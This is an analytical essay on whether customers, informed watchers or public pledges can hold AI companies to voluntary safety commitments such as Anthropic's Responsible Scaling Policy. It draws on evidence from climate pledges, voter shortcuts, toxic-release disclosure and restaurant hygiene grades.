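Anthropic hopes to change the incentives through competition, which it calls a "race to the top". *Don't rely on a race to the top*, an essay critical of the idea, describes how it is supposed to work. A company shows that it can be a leading developer and still prioritise safety. Safety then becomes a reason to choose one company over another, and competitors have to improve or lose business. Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* quotes Amodei, Anthropic's president, making the commercial case: "No one says 'we want a less safe product.'"

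She is surely right about that, but "safe" can mean several things. Dario Amodei told Fortune (2023) that many of Anthropic's early customers were businesses that wanted a model that would not behave unpredictably or make facts up. Customers notice these faults, and *Don't rely on a race to the top* accepts that competition pushes companies to fix them. But a customer who uses Claude to write code cannot see whether Anthropic has protected its model weights from state hackers. A customer may even gain from a broken promise, because a company that ignores its promise to pause can deliver a better model sooner, while the extra risk falls mostly on other people. Customers can enforce promises of this kind only if they find out about a breach that does not affect them and mind it enough to give up a product they like.

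The later policies from OpenAI and Google DeepMind are similar in structure to Anthropic's, which is some evidence that these rivals followed it. However, Dubach warns in *Two Anthropics* that the companies may have developed their policies in parallel. Even if the rivals did copy Anthropic, they may have done so to please governments or their own researchers, not because customers asked for it.

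Airlines are an awkward precedent for this view, because they compete fiercely but avoid advertising their safety. According to a Fortune (2026) article about airlines, a company that raises a fear about itself does worse than one that says nothing. In the article's account, Dario Amodei's warnings and the Responsible Scaling Policy were effective with one audience, mainly engineers, safety researchers, business buyers and investors. The comparison is imperfect, because airlines can keep quiet about safety when regulators enforce it, whereas an AI company that kept quiet about its voluntary commitments would give customers nothing to judge it by.

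Anthropic's own leaders do not seem to think that the market alone will ensure safety. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Dario Amodei told a podcast the company was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made this harder. Rogelberg (2025) quotes him as "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies making the big decisions about AI, and he wants more regulation. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer* describes another interview, in which he called for "more people willing to go against their own interests". Companies would seldom have to go against their interests if customers reliably rewarded safety.

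Anthropic's plans fit this reading. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the document Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. He concludes that Anthropic will bring in embedded outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will take its other proposed steps to slow frontier AI development only if the whole industry does. Anthropic presumably expects the market to pay for some safety, but not for the most expensive kind.

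### From a broken promise to a lost customer

A company loses customers over a broken promise only if somebody detects the breach, some of its customers learn about it, and some of those customers care enough to leave. Even then, the company regrets breaking the promise only if it loses more than it gained.

The expected penalty is therefore a product:

penalty = *d* × *a* × *c* × *q* × *N* × *V*

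Here *d* is the probability that anyone detects the breach, *a* is the share of customers who learn of it, *c* is the share of informed customers who care, and *q* is the share of concerned customers who care enough to quit. *N* is the number of customers, and *V* is what the company loses when a customer leaves. Because the terms are multiplied, one very small share is enough to make the penalty small.

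A hypothetical company has 1,000,000 subscribers who each pay $240 a year. It saves $20 million by breaking a safety promise, and somebody is certain to detect the breach. If 10% of subscribers (100,000) learn of it, 30% of those (30,000) care, and 20% of those who care (6,000) cancel, the company loses $1.44 million a year in subscriptions. After one year, it is still $18.56 million ahead.

If every subscriber learned of the breach, 60,000 of them, or 6%, would leave and the company would lose $14.4 million. The penalty would be ten times larger, but breaking the promise would still be profitable. The company would lose $20 million in a year only if about 83,000 subscribers, or 8.3%, left.

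The result depends heavily on how long those customers would have stayed. The table repeats the calculation assuming each lost subscriber would otherwise have paid for three years.

| Share of subscribers who learn of the breach | Subscribers lost | Loss over one year | Loss over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,000 | $1.44 million | $4.32 million |
| 50% | 30,000 | $7.2 million | $21.6 million |
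| 100% | 60,000 | $14.4 million | $43.2 million |

Over three years, breaking the promise becomes unprofitable once about 46% of subscribers know about it. Public awareness would then determine whether the company keeps its promise, as supporters of scorecards hope. Over one year, breaking the promise would remain profitable even if every subscriber knew.

The table probably overstates the benefit of spreading the news. People who follow AI safety are likely to hear about a breach first, and they are also the most likely to care. As the news reaches everyone else, *c* and *q* should fall. The company also saves the cost of serving the customers it loses, so the damage is smaller than the lost revenue. But the calculation leaves out people who would have subscribed and now will not. A company's subscribers also probably know more about it than the general public, so *a* could be well above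 the awareness found in national surveys.

A supporter of the view can also argue that the threat of a penalty may work even if the penalty is never imposed. If a company expects an outcry over a broken promise, it will keep the promise, so no outcry will occur. The absence of customer revolts is therefore weak evidence that companies have nothing to fear. We would learn more from cases where companies broke promises and outsiders could have noticed.

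### How older promises have fared

Corporate climate targets provide hundreds of such cases. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) studied 1,041 firms that had set targets to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. They used disclosures to CDP, which runs the largest collection of company climate data. Of these firms, 633 met their targets, 88 failed, and 320 stopped mentioning the target and never disclosed the result.

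Some of the 320 firms had replaced the old target with a more ambitious one. But Jiang and colleagues could calculate the outcome for firms that had promised a fixed cut in total emissions, and 63% of those would have missed their targets. It can be hard for an outsider to tell whether a firm kept its promise, as Finnair's case shows. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that in 2017 the airline promised to cut its emissions intensity by about 17% from 2013 levels by 2020. In 2020, its financial statements did not mention the target, and Finnair had two new ones instead, for 2025 and 2045.

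Hardly any news of the failures reached the public. The media covered only 3 of the 88 firms that missed their targets, and all three had admitted the failure in their own reports. Jiang and colleagues found no coverage of the 320 disappearances. By contrast, 12 firms issued press releases about meeting their targets, and all 12 got coverage.

The firms that missed their targets do not appear to have been penalized. Jiang and colleagues found no significant change in their share prices, media sentiment, environmental ratings or number of shareholder proposals on the environment. Yet media sentiment and ratings had improved when firms first announced the targets. A firm could therefore benefit from making a promise and then, in most cases, break it without attracting much attention. With only 88 failures to study, the researchers could have missed a small penalty, but a small penalty would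 not deter many companies.

Two exceptions support the view that publicity matters. The press reported in headlines that Kraft Heinz and FedEx had missed their targets, and from the day before the article to ten days after it, their shares performed 5.8% and 4.2% worse than expected, respectively. Both companies also received environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. Two cases cannot prove much, since other news also moves share prices. But they do suggest an incentive to hide failures, because the press learned of these from the companies' own admissions. A company that logs its changes openly, as Anthropic does, may be easier to punish than one that deletes a page.

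The study's results also count against the claim that promises hold *only* if the public watches, since about 61% of the firms met their targets although almost nobody was checking. Bauer (2026) used news reports to study American companies' climate pledges and found that the pledges raised share prices and predicted sizeable falls in emissions, so investors may provide some of the incentive that customers do not. Jiang and colleagues saw no market reaction to announcements, but many of the targets they studied never made the news. Firms may also choose targets that they expect to meet anyway. A promise to stop building a profitable model is different, because the company has to keep it when doing so costs the most.

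### What buyers know and what they do

News coverage alone may not help much if buyers do not understand the promise. BusinessGreen's *Poll* describes an older YouGov poll of 1,819 people in which about two-thirds could not name a company that took environmental sustainability seriously, though some of them may have been cynical rather than ignorant. A German consumer advice centre tested knowledge more directly and found that only 3% of people knew in detail what a "climate neutral" label meant, according to Clean Energy Wire. Environmentally conscious shoppers were more likely than average to believe, wrongly, that the label committed the manufacturer to cutting its own emissions. This is discouraging for the penalty model, which requires people who care about a promise to understand it.

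People will pay for promises they do not understand. *Climate Pledges and Greenwashing*, by Vittoria Battocletti and colleagues (2025), reports experiments with samples of 300 and 1,500 US residents and an eye-tracking study of 500 people. Participants did not know what the most common climate pledges meant, but were willing to pay considerably more for products that carried them. Klement's *Would you pay up for climate pledges?* puts the premium at about $7 on a $25 gift card. The premium did not depend on whether the company had promised to be "carbon neutral" or "net zero", though the two pledges mean different things.

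Battocletti and colleagues then tried explaining the pledges. The participants looked at the explanations, but those facing real choices did not change what they would pay. In the eye-tracking study, which showed people several products and much other information, the explanations increased confusion. Özdemir Oluk (2026), in *Transparency of Carbon-Neutral Labels*, found a similar result among 1,339 British tea buyers. She had them choose between teas to measure how much they valued each feature. They would not pay more for a label that explained how the company had achieved neutrality, and they did not prefer real reductions to offsets, which are payments for cuts made elsewhere.

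If AI customers behave like this, a company could weaken a safety commitment and keep most of the goodwill. Customers would give more weight to the policy's title than to its terms. Anthropic kept the title of its Responsible Scaling Policy when it removed the promise to pause.

People are much harsher in what they say about broken promises. C2ES's *Consumer Attitudes on Corporate Climate Action* (2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,000 registered American voters, in which 71% called it opportunistic or wrong for companies to retreat from climate commitments under political pressure. C2ES, which favours climate action, concludes that a retreat puts sales at risk, but disapproving of a company is easy, and customers may find it much harder to leave.

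The same survey gives a reason to doubt people's accounts of their own boycotts. About a quarter said they had stopped buying from a company because it took steps to *reduce* its environmental impact, yet only 12% thought companies were doing too much to limit their impact on the climate. So at least around half of those who reported such a boycott had no general objection to these efforts. Some probably misread the question, and others may have remembered being annoyed and assumed they had acted on it.

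In *Willingness to Pay for Carbon Mitigation*, Rodemeier (2023) reports an experiment in which a delivery service offered carbon offsets to 255,000 customers. The company subsidised the price for some customers and increased the amount of carbon each offset would remove for others. Customers bought more offsets when the price fell, but not when each offset removed more carbon. They seem to have been paying for the feeling of having helped, or for something else that did not depend on the amount of carbon removed. A simple treatment made customers respond to that amount, so their indifference could be changed.

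Beneke also found that superficial awareness of the social responsibility programmes at South Africa's four major retail banks had very little effect on customers' behaviour, so depth of knowledge may matter. A person who has vaguely heard that an AI company "changed its safety policy" has a similarly superficial awareness.

None of these studies is about AI, and people may care more about a technology that frightens them than about the carbon footprint of the tea they buy. But the climate evidence suggests that *a*, *c* and *q* can all be small at once, and that buyers who know about a promise often do not know what would count as breaking it.

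### A few very large customers

AI companies get much of their money from businesses, but the argument so far treats customers as individuals. Two unnamed customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, according to Cheng (2026), in *Anthropic招股书，全招了*, a Chinese article on the company's share filing that cites Reuters. Each was worth about $550 million a year, or as much as 2.3 million people paying $240. In the invented example, 60,000 angry subscribers could not make a $20 million breach unprofitable, but a 4% chance of losing one customer of this size for a year would.

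Many of Anthropic's large customers can also leave easily because, Cheng reports, they have no long-term contract. Anthropic has committed to enormous payments for computing, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that a fall in demand would reduce its margins. A large business can also pay somebody to read a frontier safety policy, whereas an individual subscriber has little reason to read one. In the model, public ignorance would then hardly matter, as long as a few purchasing departments were watching.

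Anthropic tells investors that its reputation matters, and its filing lists even Dario Amodei's personal reputation among the risks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). However, the "reputational harm" described in the filing would follow if models developed too fast for adequate safety measures (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). A business customer may well leave after a safety incident, especially one that affects its own systems, but it has much less reason to leave over a broken promise that has not yet hurt anyone.

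Large customers may also depend on the preferences of smaller ones. According to Cheng, some investors have guessed that the two big customers are Cursor and GitHub Copilot, coding tools that let their users choose among several companies' models. If the guess is right, Anthropic's income from them depends largely on which model individual programmers pick. Like the subscribers in the example, these programmers would have to know and care about a breach for it to affect that income.

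A powerful customer can push a company to break a promise. In the Pentagon dispute, the Pentagon knew which two limits Anthropic had set on military use and threatened the company for keeping them. Giving more buying power to a few well-informed customers therefore helps only with promises that those customers want the company to keep.

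## The view that a few informed watchers are enough

Most people will never check whether an AI company has kept its promises, which is understandable because checking takes time and one person's vote or purchase changes almost nothing. The economist Anthony Downs (1957) made this argument about voters in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, and the result is usually called *rational ignorance*. OpenStax's *Voter Participation and Costs of Elections* describes the textbook version, in which a rational voter sees that a single vote is extremely unlikely to decide an election and concludes that becoming informed isn't worth the effort.

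Suppose that keeping track of AI companies' commitments takes a voter ten hours a year, and that the voter values each hour at $20, for a total cost of $200. If the better election result would be worth $10,000 to this voter, and one vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election, the expected benefit of voting the right way is a tenth of a cent. A single customer has similarly little effect. In the invented example above, where a company saved $20 million by breaking a promise, one cancelled $240 subscription would offset about 0.001% of the saving.

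The calculation is different for a voter who cares about other people. If the better result were worth $100 to each of 330 million Americans, a 1 in 10 million chance of causing it would be worth $3,300, far more than the $200 of time. But the ten hours are useful only if they change the person's vote, which they rarely will when the candidates hardly differ on AI.

Downs's reasoning is also too strong, because it implies that nobody should bother to vote. Zaller (2003), in *A New Standard of News Quality*, repeats a colleague's remark that someone going out to vote is more likely to be mugged than to decide the election. Millions of people vote anyway, so they cannot be acting strictly on this reasoning, but it still largely explains why so few of them read frontier safety policies.

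Rational ignorance may harm the public as a whole even if it is reasonable for each person. Some political scientists think democracies cope with it because a few people keep watch and the rest respond when those few raise enough alarm. Downs pointed out that voters can leave most of the work of gathering information to others. Parties, unions, businesses and campaign groups study the issues and share their conclusions for free. These groups are biased, but their biases are usually well known, so voters can allow for them.

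### Watching without studying

The sociologist Michael Schudson (1998), in *Changing Concepts of Democracy*, argues that a citizen's duty is only "monitorial", which means scanning the headlines and being ready to act if something goes wrong. He compares the *monitorial citizen* to parents beside a swimming pool, who are not gathering information but would jump up if a child got into trouble. We don't pasteurise our own milk, he says, because we rely on processors and government inspectors, and he sees no reason to expect people to be "political backpackers" who do everything for themselves.

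The milk example is less reassuring for voluntary commitments, because a government inspector has legal powers, whereas a company can often choose who checks its promises. Schudson also concedes that monitorial citizens may not know what to do with what they know.

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, made a related argument about the US Congress, which scholars had long accused of neglecting its duty to supervise federal agencies. Congress could use "police patrols", examining a sample of what the agencies do to look for violations, but most of the sample would be in order and most violations would fall outside it. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress prefers "fire alarms". It writes laws that help aggrieved citizens complain, for example by making regulators hold public hearings, and then deals with the complaints. This apparent neglect may therefore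 be an efficient way to supervise a huge bureaucracy.

Electoral incentives could also explain the same behaviour. Brookings (2016) notes that fire-alarm oversight attracts headlines, while members of Congress get little electoral reward for routine monitoring. Congress might then prefer fire alarms even where routine monitoring would work better.

Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on complaints, also needs someone to notice the problem. When an agency treats a business unfairly, the business knows and can complain. But if an AI company protects its model weights less well than it promised, no customer or citizen feels any harm until someone steals the weights and uses them. Only people who can see inside the company, such as its employees and any outside evaluators it admits, could complain in time.

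Zaller, a political scientist, adapted the idea to journalism. He thinks it unrealistic to expect mass-market news to inform everyone about every major issue. He argues that news should work like a burglar alarm, with coverage of acute problems that is fairly rare but so loud and dramatic that even inattentive people cannot miss it. He prefers "burglar" to "fire" partly because a fire alarm mainly alerts officials, and he wants news to alert ordinary people.

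Some of Zaller's evidence comes from Douglas Arnold's study of how 25 local newspapers covered their members of Congress. In the five races where the incumbent lost or came close to losing, the papers published an average of 81 articles on the campaign, compared with about 18 in the other 17 races. Zaller also found that local papers had covered all nine complaints that the House Ethics Committee had ruled on since 1990. He concludes that members can expect voters to hear about serious misconduct and so have a reason to behave. However, one of the five close races got only 16 articles, so local papers do not always alert voters.

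In this account, voters get involved only after party activists and potential challengers have read the incumbent's record, decided whether it is worth attacking, and made the race competitive. The system works because an opposition party gains from finding fault. Rival AI companies may not have the same incentive. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that four leading developers had all weakened or dropped their pause pledges. If so, none of the four has much to gain from drawing attention to the subject.

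Zaller also doubts that more information would make people fairer judges. In surveys about the Watergate and Lewinsky scandals, well-informed Democrats and Republicans disagreed more about how to treat the president than poorly informed ones did. Similarly, well-informed voters may be the quickest to excuse an AI company that their side likes. Democrats are already much more likely than Republicans to recognise Anthropic's name.

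Bennett (2003), in *The Burglar Alarm That Just Keeps Ringing*, replied that the news already consists largely of alarms, many of them false. In the early 1990s, American television was full of violent crime while murder rates were falling. Politicians took up the issue, and the "three strikes" laws that followed sent many people to prison, often for fairly minor offences. Bennett added that owners of real burglar alarms can be fined for repeated false alarms, but Zaller's proposal has no way to detect or punish false alarms in the news.

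Bennett's other objection, which is more serious for AI promises, is that Zaller's standard does nothing about a problem that sets off no alarm. Journalists cover an issue most readily when officials are fighting about it in public, so a problem that no powerful person wants to raise may get very little attention. In February 2026, the Pentagon dispute set a cabinet secretary against a company, the sort of conflict Bennett has in mind. Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause that same month had no comparable official opponent, although it concerned a more demanding commitment.

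Zaller answers that reporters should look for small problems before they become big. This is sensible, but looking for small problems is a form of patrol. Alarms and patrols therefore work best together, as Bennett says of the two standards of news.

### Voting on a shortcut

People who hear an alarm still have to decide what to think about it. The best-known evidence that they can do this without much knowledge comes from *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (Lupia 1994). In November 1988 Californians voted on five complicated, competing measures on car insurance. The campaigns spent more than $80 million, most of it from the insurance industry. Neither major party had united behind any of the measures, so voters could not just follow their party.

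Lupia surveyed voters as they left the polls. He asked which measures would introduce no-fault insurance, give discounts to good drivers, limit lawyers' fees or stop insurers from setting prices by neighbourhood. He also asked whether they knew which measures the insurance industry supported. This let him compare people who knew what the measures contained with people who knew only the industry's position.

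The table shows how many percentage points each group's vote differed from the vote of people who knew both things. The sponsors come from the Los Angeles Times' *Nader’s Proposal Is Sole Insurance Plan Favored*, a report on a pre-election poll.

| Measure and sponsor | Knew the industry's position, but little about content | Knew the content, but not the industry's position | Knew neither |
|---|---|---|---|
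| Proposition 100, trial lawyers | 0.5 | 20.0 | 27.8 |
| Proposition 101, a state legislator and an insurance executive | 2.4 | 5.6 | 7.7 |
| Proposition 103, consumer advocate Ralph Nader | 0.6 | 12.9 | 49.4 |
| Proposition 104, insurance industry | 0.0 | 8.7 | 17.8 |
| Proposition 106, insurance industry | 2.0 | 26.4 | 34.8 |

Voters who knew little except the industry's position voted almost exactly like the best-informed group. On Nader's measure, those who knew neither the industry's position nor what was in the measures differed from the best-informed group by 49 points. Knowing the industry's position even seems to have helped voters more than knowing what was in the measures.

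The figures are less impressive than they look, because Lupia's test of knowledge was too easy. It gave a point for every wrong answer that a voter left unticked. Somebody who ticked nothing could score 13 out of 20, and 10 was enough to count as well informed. More than half of people guessing fairly sensibly would have passed. If each wrong answer loses a point and each blank counts for nothing, the gap between the first group and the best-informed voters rises to between 3 and 8 points. For people who knew neither thing, the gap is between 11 and 36. The pattern still holds, but more weakly. Lupia also could not assign knowledge at random, so people who had noticed the industry's position may have differed from the rest in other ways.

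People can also vote like the well-informed without getting what they want. In *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins interviewed 1,002 San Diego voters in November 2008 about Proposition 7, which would have required half of California's electricity to come from renewable sources by 2025. Early in the interview, they asked whether people wanted much more renewable power even if it raised their bills. Later they asked how people had voted, whether the energy companies had supported the measure, and two factual questions about it. The companies had spent almost $30 million opposing it.

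Burnett and colleagues found, as Lupia had, that people who knew the companies' position voted much like people who knew the facts. But neither group voted in line with its stated preferences any more often than people who lacked both kinds of knowledge. Overall, 26% voted against their stated preference. The share was 36% among supporters of renewable power and 12.5% among opponents, perhaps because people vote no when a measure confuses them. Some supporters may also have thought that Proposition 7 was a bad way to promote renewable power, in which case their votes were not mistakes.

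A shortcut works only if people trust the right source. *Models from The Democratic Dilemma* (Lupia, 2004) presents a formal model of when they should. In a simplified version, a voter has no idea which of two options is better, but an adviser knows. With probability *c*, the two want the same thing and the adviser tells the truth. Otherwise, the adviser lies. The advice is therefore right with probability *c*, so following it beats tossing a coin only if *c* is above one half.

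Outside checks can make up for a lack of trust. Suppose that, with probability *v*, somebody corrects the advice before the voter hears it. The chance that it is right becomes

*v* + (1 − *v*) × *c*

If a voter thinks there is only a 30% chance that an adviser is on the same side, following the advice is worse than guessing. If there is also a 50% chance that false advice will be corrected, the advice is right 65% of the time. Penalties for lying can have a similar effect. Lupia and McCubbins tested this by paying people a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly, with another participant advising them. People followed the advice and benefited from it when the penalty for lying or the chance of verification was high enough.

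For AI promises, this suggests that the public doesn't need to trust the companies or their critics very much, as long as somebody checks what they say. But the shortcut can fail. Lupia (1991), in *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes*, found that without credible sources even rational voters may choose the option that leads to their least preferred result, which lets wealthy interests manipulate the outcome. In the 1988 campaign, the insurance industry funded groups that appeared to speak for consumers, and voters who took those groups' endorsements at face value were misled.

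### Pollution figures and restaurant windows

Lupia's voters had to cast a ballot. In some cases, publishing information also seems to have changed what companies did, although very few people examined the information. The political scientist David Primo observes that voters are unlikely to look at disclosure data from ballot campaigns themselves and usually get it through the media or interest groups.

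The US Toxics Release Inventory is the classic example. After a chemical leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984, Congress required American manufacturers to report each year how much of each listed toxic chemical their plants released. In *Pollution as News*, Hamilton (1995) found that journalists were more likely to write about companies with larger releases, and that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the government first published the figures, in 1989. Though that is a small sum for a large manufacturer, Konar and Cohen (1997) found in *Information as Regulation* that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries.

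The companies supply the figures for these reported reductions themselves. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared the figures with readings from government air monitors and found that the readings did not always show the large reductions that companies had reported. New environmental laws were also taking effect at the time, so we cannot attribute all of the real reductions to disclosure.

AI safety commitments are closer to corporate climate targets than to reports under the Toxics Release Inventory. Companies could choose their own climate targets and later replace them or quietly stop mentioning them, and Jiang and colleagues found no clear market reaction when targets were missed. The Toxics Release Inventory legally required companies to report their releases in pounds of named chemicals, and investors saw every company's figures on the same day.

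In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows, with an A for an inspection score of 90 or more, a B for the 80s and a C for the 70s. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to differences in hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. Diners could see a single letter while deciding where to eat, without having to read an inspection report.

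The most important of these findings has not held up. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck southern California shortly before the cards appeared, so illness was bound to fall afterwards. When they applied the same method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same improvement.

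The higher inspection scores are not conclusive either, since an inspector who knows that a B will hurt a restaurant may be tempted to raise its score to an A. Ho (2012) reported in *Fudging the Nudge* that almost every restaurant in San Diego had an A, so the grades did little to help diners choose between them.

The pollution figures are therefore the better evidence for the view. They suggest that a simple, comparable measure can affect companies if it reaches people who are about to make a decision, in that case mostly investors. Restaurant grades have the right format for customers, but it is much less clear that they made anybody safer. Both relied on the government's legal powers to make manufacturers report and to inspect kitchens. Watchdog groups publish similar grades for AI companies but don't have those powers.

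### Bad shortcuts, captured alarms and late ones

Shortcuts may work worst for the people who most need them, those who know the least. In *Advantages and Disadvantages of Cognitive Heuristics in Political Decision Making*, Lau and Redlawsk (2001) ran mock presidential campaigns on computers and recorded what information people looked at. Almost everyone used shortcuts such as party labels, endorsements and polls. These generally helped politically knowledgeable people choose the candidate who suited them best, but made less knowledgeable people more likely to choose wrongly.

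A defender can reply that some shortcuts are much better than others. "The insurance industry wants this" is easy to interpret because people know roughly what insurers want. Lupia writes in *Are the State's Voters Up to the Task?*, a piece for newspaper readers, that voters need to find the shortcuts "that match their mind-set". Such shortcuts are harder to find with AI. When several companies endorse a safety rule, a voter cannot easily tell whether they think it necessary, expect it to hurt smaller rivals, or know that it will change nothing. People who judge Meta's AI by their opinion of Facebook are also using a shortcut, but they learn very little from it about Meta's frontier safety policy.

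Alarms can also fail because of the watchers' own interests. A watcher who depends on a company for money, access or future employment has a reason to keep quiet, and one with a cause to promote has a reason to exaggerate. Having several watchers with different interests helps, since each can expose the others' mistakes. In the model above, even a biased source is useful if somebody checks it, but whoever does the checking also needs money and access and may come to depend on a company in the same way.

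Not every accurate alarm from informed watchers gets a response. The public may have heard too many already, or nobody with power may care. This weakens the argument that companies behave well because they expect an alarm, since an alarm deters them only if they also expect it to have consequences.

The hardest objection concerns timing. A fire alarm is useful because the fire brigade can usually save most of the building. But if thieves copy a model's weights, the company cannot get them back, and punishing a company cannot undo a catastrophe it caused. In such cases, watchers have to raise the alarm when the company breaks its promise, before the harm occurs.

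Watchers can sometimes raise an alarm before any harm occurs, because most safety commitments are precautions. A company normally skips a test or weakens a safeguard some time before any terrible outcome, if any does follow. In 2024, for example, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late, a breach that apparently harmed nobody. But the company raised that alarm itself, and the public rarely gets excited about precautions.

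### What would have to be true of AI companies

The view is a claim about how particular institutions work, so it could be right about one promise and wrong about another. For a given promise, it needs all of the following:

- **Somebody outside the company's control can detect a breach.** If the only evidence is what the company chooses to publish, there is no independent watcher.
- **The promise is definite and lasts long enough to check.** A watcher cannot report a breach of a commitment that is too vague to break, or that the company rewrote first.
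- **The watcher gains by speaking up, or at least can afford to.** It matters who pays the watchers and whether the company can cut off their access.
- **The warning reaches people who can act on it, and they can tell whether to believe it.** These need not be ordinary citizens. They may be regulators, investors or large customers. If they are voters, they need at least one reliable cue, such as the position of a group whose interests they understand.
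- **Those people can make the breach cost more than it saves.** A well-informed audience with no power is not enough.
- **All this happens before the harm becomes irreversible.**

Anthropic's promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months does well on the first two counts, because anyone can see whether a report has appeared on time. Its promise to protect model weights does much worse, because outsiders can check the protections only if the company grants them access.

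## The view that public promises weaken the demand for law

Some critics of self-regulation think that wider knowledge of AI companies' promises might do harm, whereas on the two views discussed so far it does none. A well-publicised promise can persuade people that somebody is dealing with the problem, so they press less hard for a law. A company can later withdraw the promise, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause, and by then the best chance of passing a law may be gone.

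The danger would be greatest for people who hear about a promise and then stop following news about it. Someone who read in July 2023 that seven companies had made safety commitments at the White House, and has read nothing about them since, could easily believe that the problem was being dealt with. A campaign to publicize pledges might put more people in this position, because telling the public that a promise exists is much easier than keeping everyone informed about what became of it.

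### The critics

The AI Now Institute comes closest to holding this view. In *What normal Americans not AI companies want for AI*, a press interview that the institute republished, Sarah Myers West says the evidence shows that "self-regulatory approaches don't work". She also criticises the way OpenAI phrases its calls for regulation. OpenAI asks for rules on artificial general intelligence, or on models above some threshold, and West points out that such rules would leave out everything the company already sells. The journalist, rather than West, concludes that tech companies support certain moves to preempt bolder reform.

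West and her colleague Amba Kak more sharply criticized US senators' nine closed-door "insight forums" on AI. In an AI Now Institute statement, they called the forums a "stalling tactic" that diverted momentum for regulation into a process dominated by industry. The forums produced proposals rather than company promises, but West and Kak describe the same effect, in which apparent progress uses up the time available to pass a law.

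The AI Now Institute does not object to every promise. According to its *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing*, Kak praised commitments to test models before release while attending an international summit, but warned about "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors".

Other critics made related points when the White House announced its first set of commitments. In *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI*, Linda Griffin of Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, complained that big companies were trying to assure the public and lawmakers that they knew best, as they had in the early days of the internet and social media (Griffin (2023)). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, said that voluntary commitments "are not enough when it comes to Big Tech" (EPIC (2023)). EPIC's claim is weaker, since a promise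 can be inadequate without making a law less likely.

West's position is difficult to reconcile with her remark to the same journalist that people had learned from a decade of crises caused by technology. If they have, a new pledge should not reassure many of them. Her complaint about the forums avoids this problem because it concerns Congress. A pledge could forestall a law by satisfying a few dozen legislators, even if no voter ever heard of it, and public awareness of the pledge would then make little difference.

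### Experiments on voluntary programmes

The best evidence that promises can weaken the demand for law comes from environmental policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments on how voters, activists and government officials respond to voluntary environmental programmes, in which firms limit their own behaviour without being legally required to. Audubon, a bird conservation organisation, helped them reach the activists. Relatively modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter government regulation.

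The word "modest" matters because a company would gain little by heading off a law if it had to do nearly as much voluntarily. These results suggest that it can offer much less.

The results for activists and officials also cast doubt on the view that a few informed watchers are enough. Environmental activists presumably know more about pollution than most voters, and officials know more about regulation. Yet a modest programme softened their demands too, so expertise does not seem to protect people from this effect. A watchdog group that has spent years persuading AI companies to sign a pledge may also be reluctant to call the pledge worthless.

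Malhotra and colleagues found the strongest effects when every company in an industry joined. If the same holds for AI, the Seoul commitments should reduce pressure for a law more than any one company's frontier safety policy, because all the leading developers in the earlier table signed them. The White House Accord of 2026, which Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, should have a somewhat weaker effect than the Seoul commitments. Governments usually treat a long list of signatories as a success, but a long list may also make a pledge a more effective substitute for legislation.

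Pre-emption would also explain why companies make promises that customers hardly notice. In a 2019 article for Stanford's business school, Malhotra mentions evidence that consumers are sensitive to price and don't care much about corporate social responsibility. A firm may still want to signal to citizens, activists and politicians that it is solving a problem by itself and that onerous rules are unnecessary. In the invented example where a company saved $20 million by breaking a promise, angry subscribers could not make the breach unprofitable. But if the promise had delayed a law that would have cost the company $50 million, it would have been worth making even if no subscriber ever read it.

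The Swiss study *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021) also supports this view. It used a national referendum to examine how much citizens want the state to control what companies do in other countries, and concluded that voluntary initiatives can reduce that demand. The subject resembles AI in that voters have little chance to see for themselves how a firm behaves abroad or inside a data centre.

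Weaker demand for a law is not always bad. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* notes that self-regulation can reduce transaction costs, though the benefits may be smaller than those of government regulation and depend on firms making a genuine effort. In a formal model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays. Delay is probably worse in AI than in most industries, since a law delayed by three years may have been written for models that nobody uses any more.

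### What is missing for AI

Nobody seems to have repeated the Malhotra experiment with AI companies' safety commitments. The nearest equivalent is *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), in which a representative sample of 2,142 Americans received either positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic about that effect, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI.

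This shows that good news about AI can reduce support for regulating it. But the news was about AI's effect on the environment, and people may be more suspicious of a company's promise about its own conduct. In a closer test, researchers would tell one group about a pledge, a second group about the pledge and its later withdrawal, and a third group nothing. If the second group supported a law less than the third did, the pledge would still be falsely reassuring people after its withdrawal. If the second group supported a law more, breaking the pledge would have helped the campaign for one.

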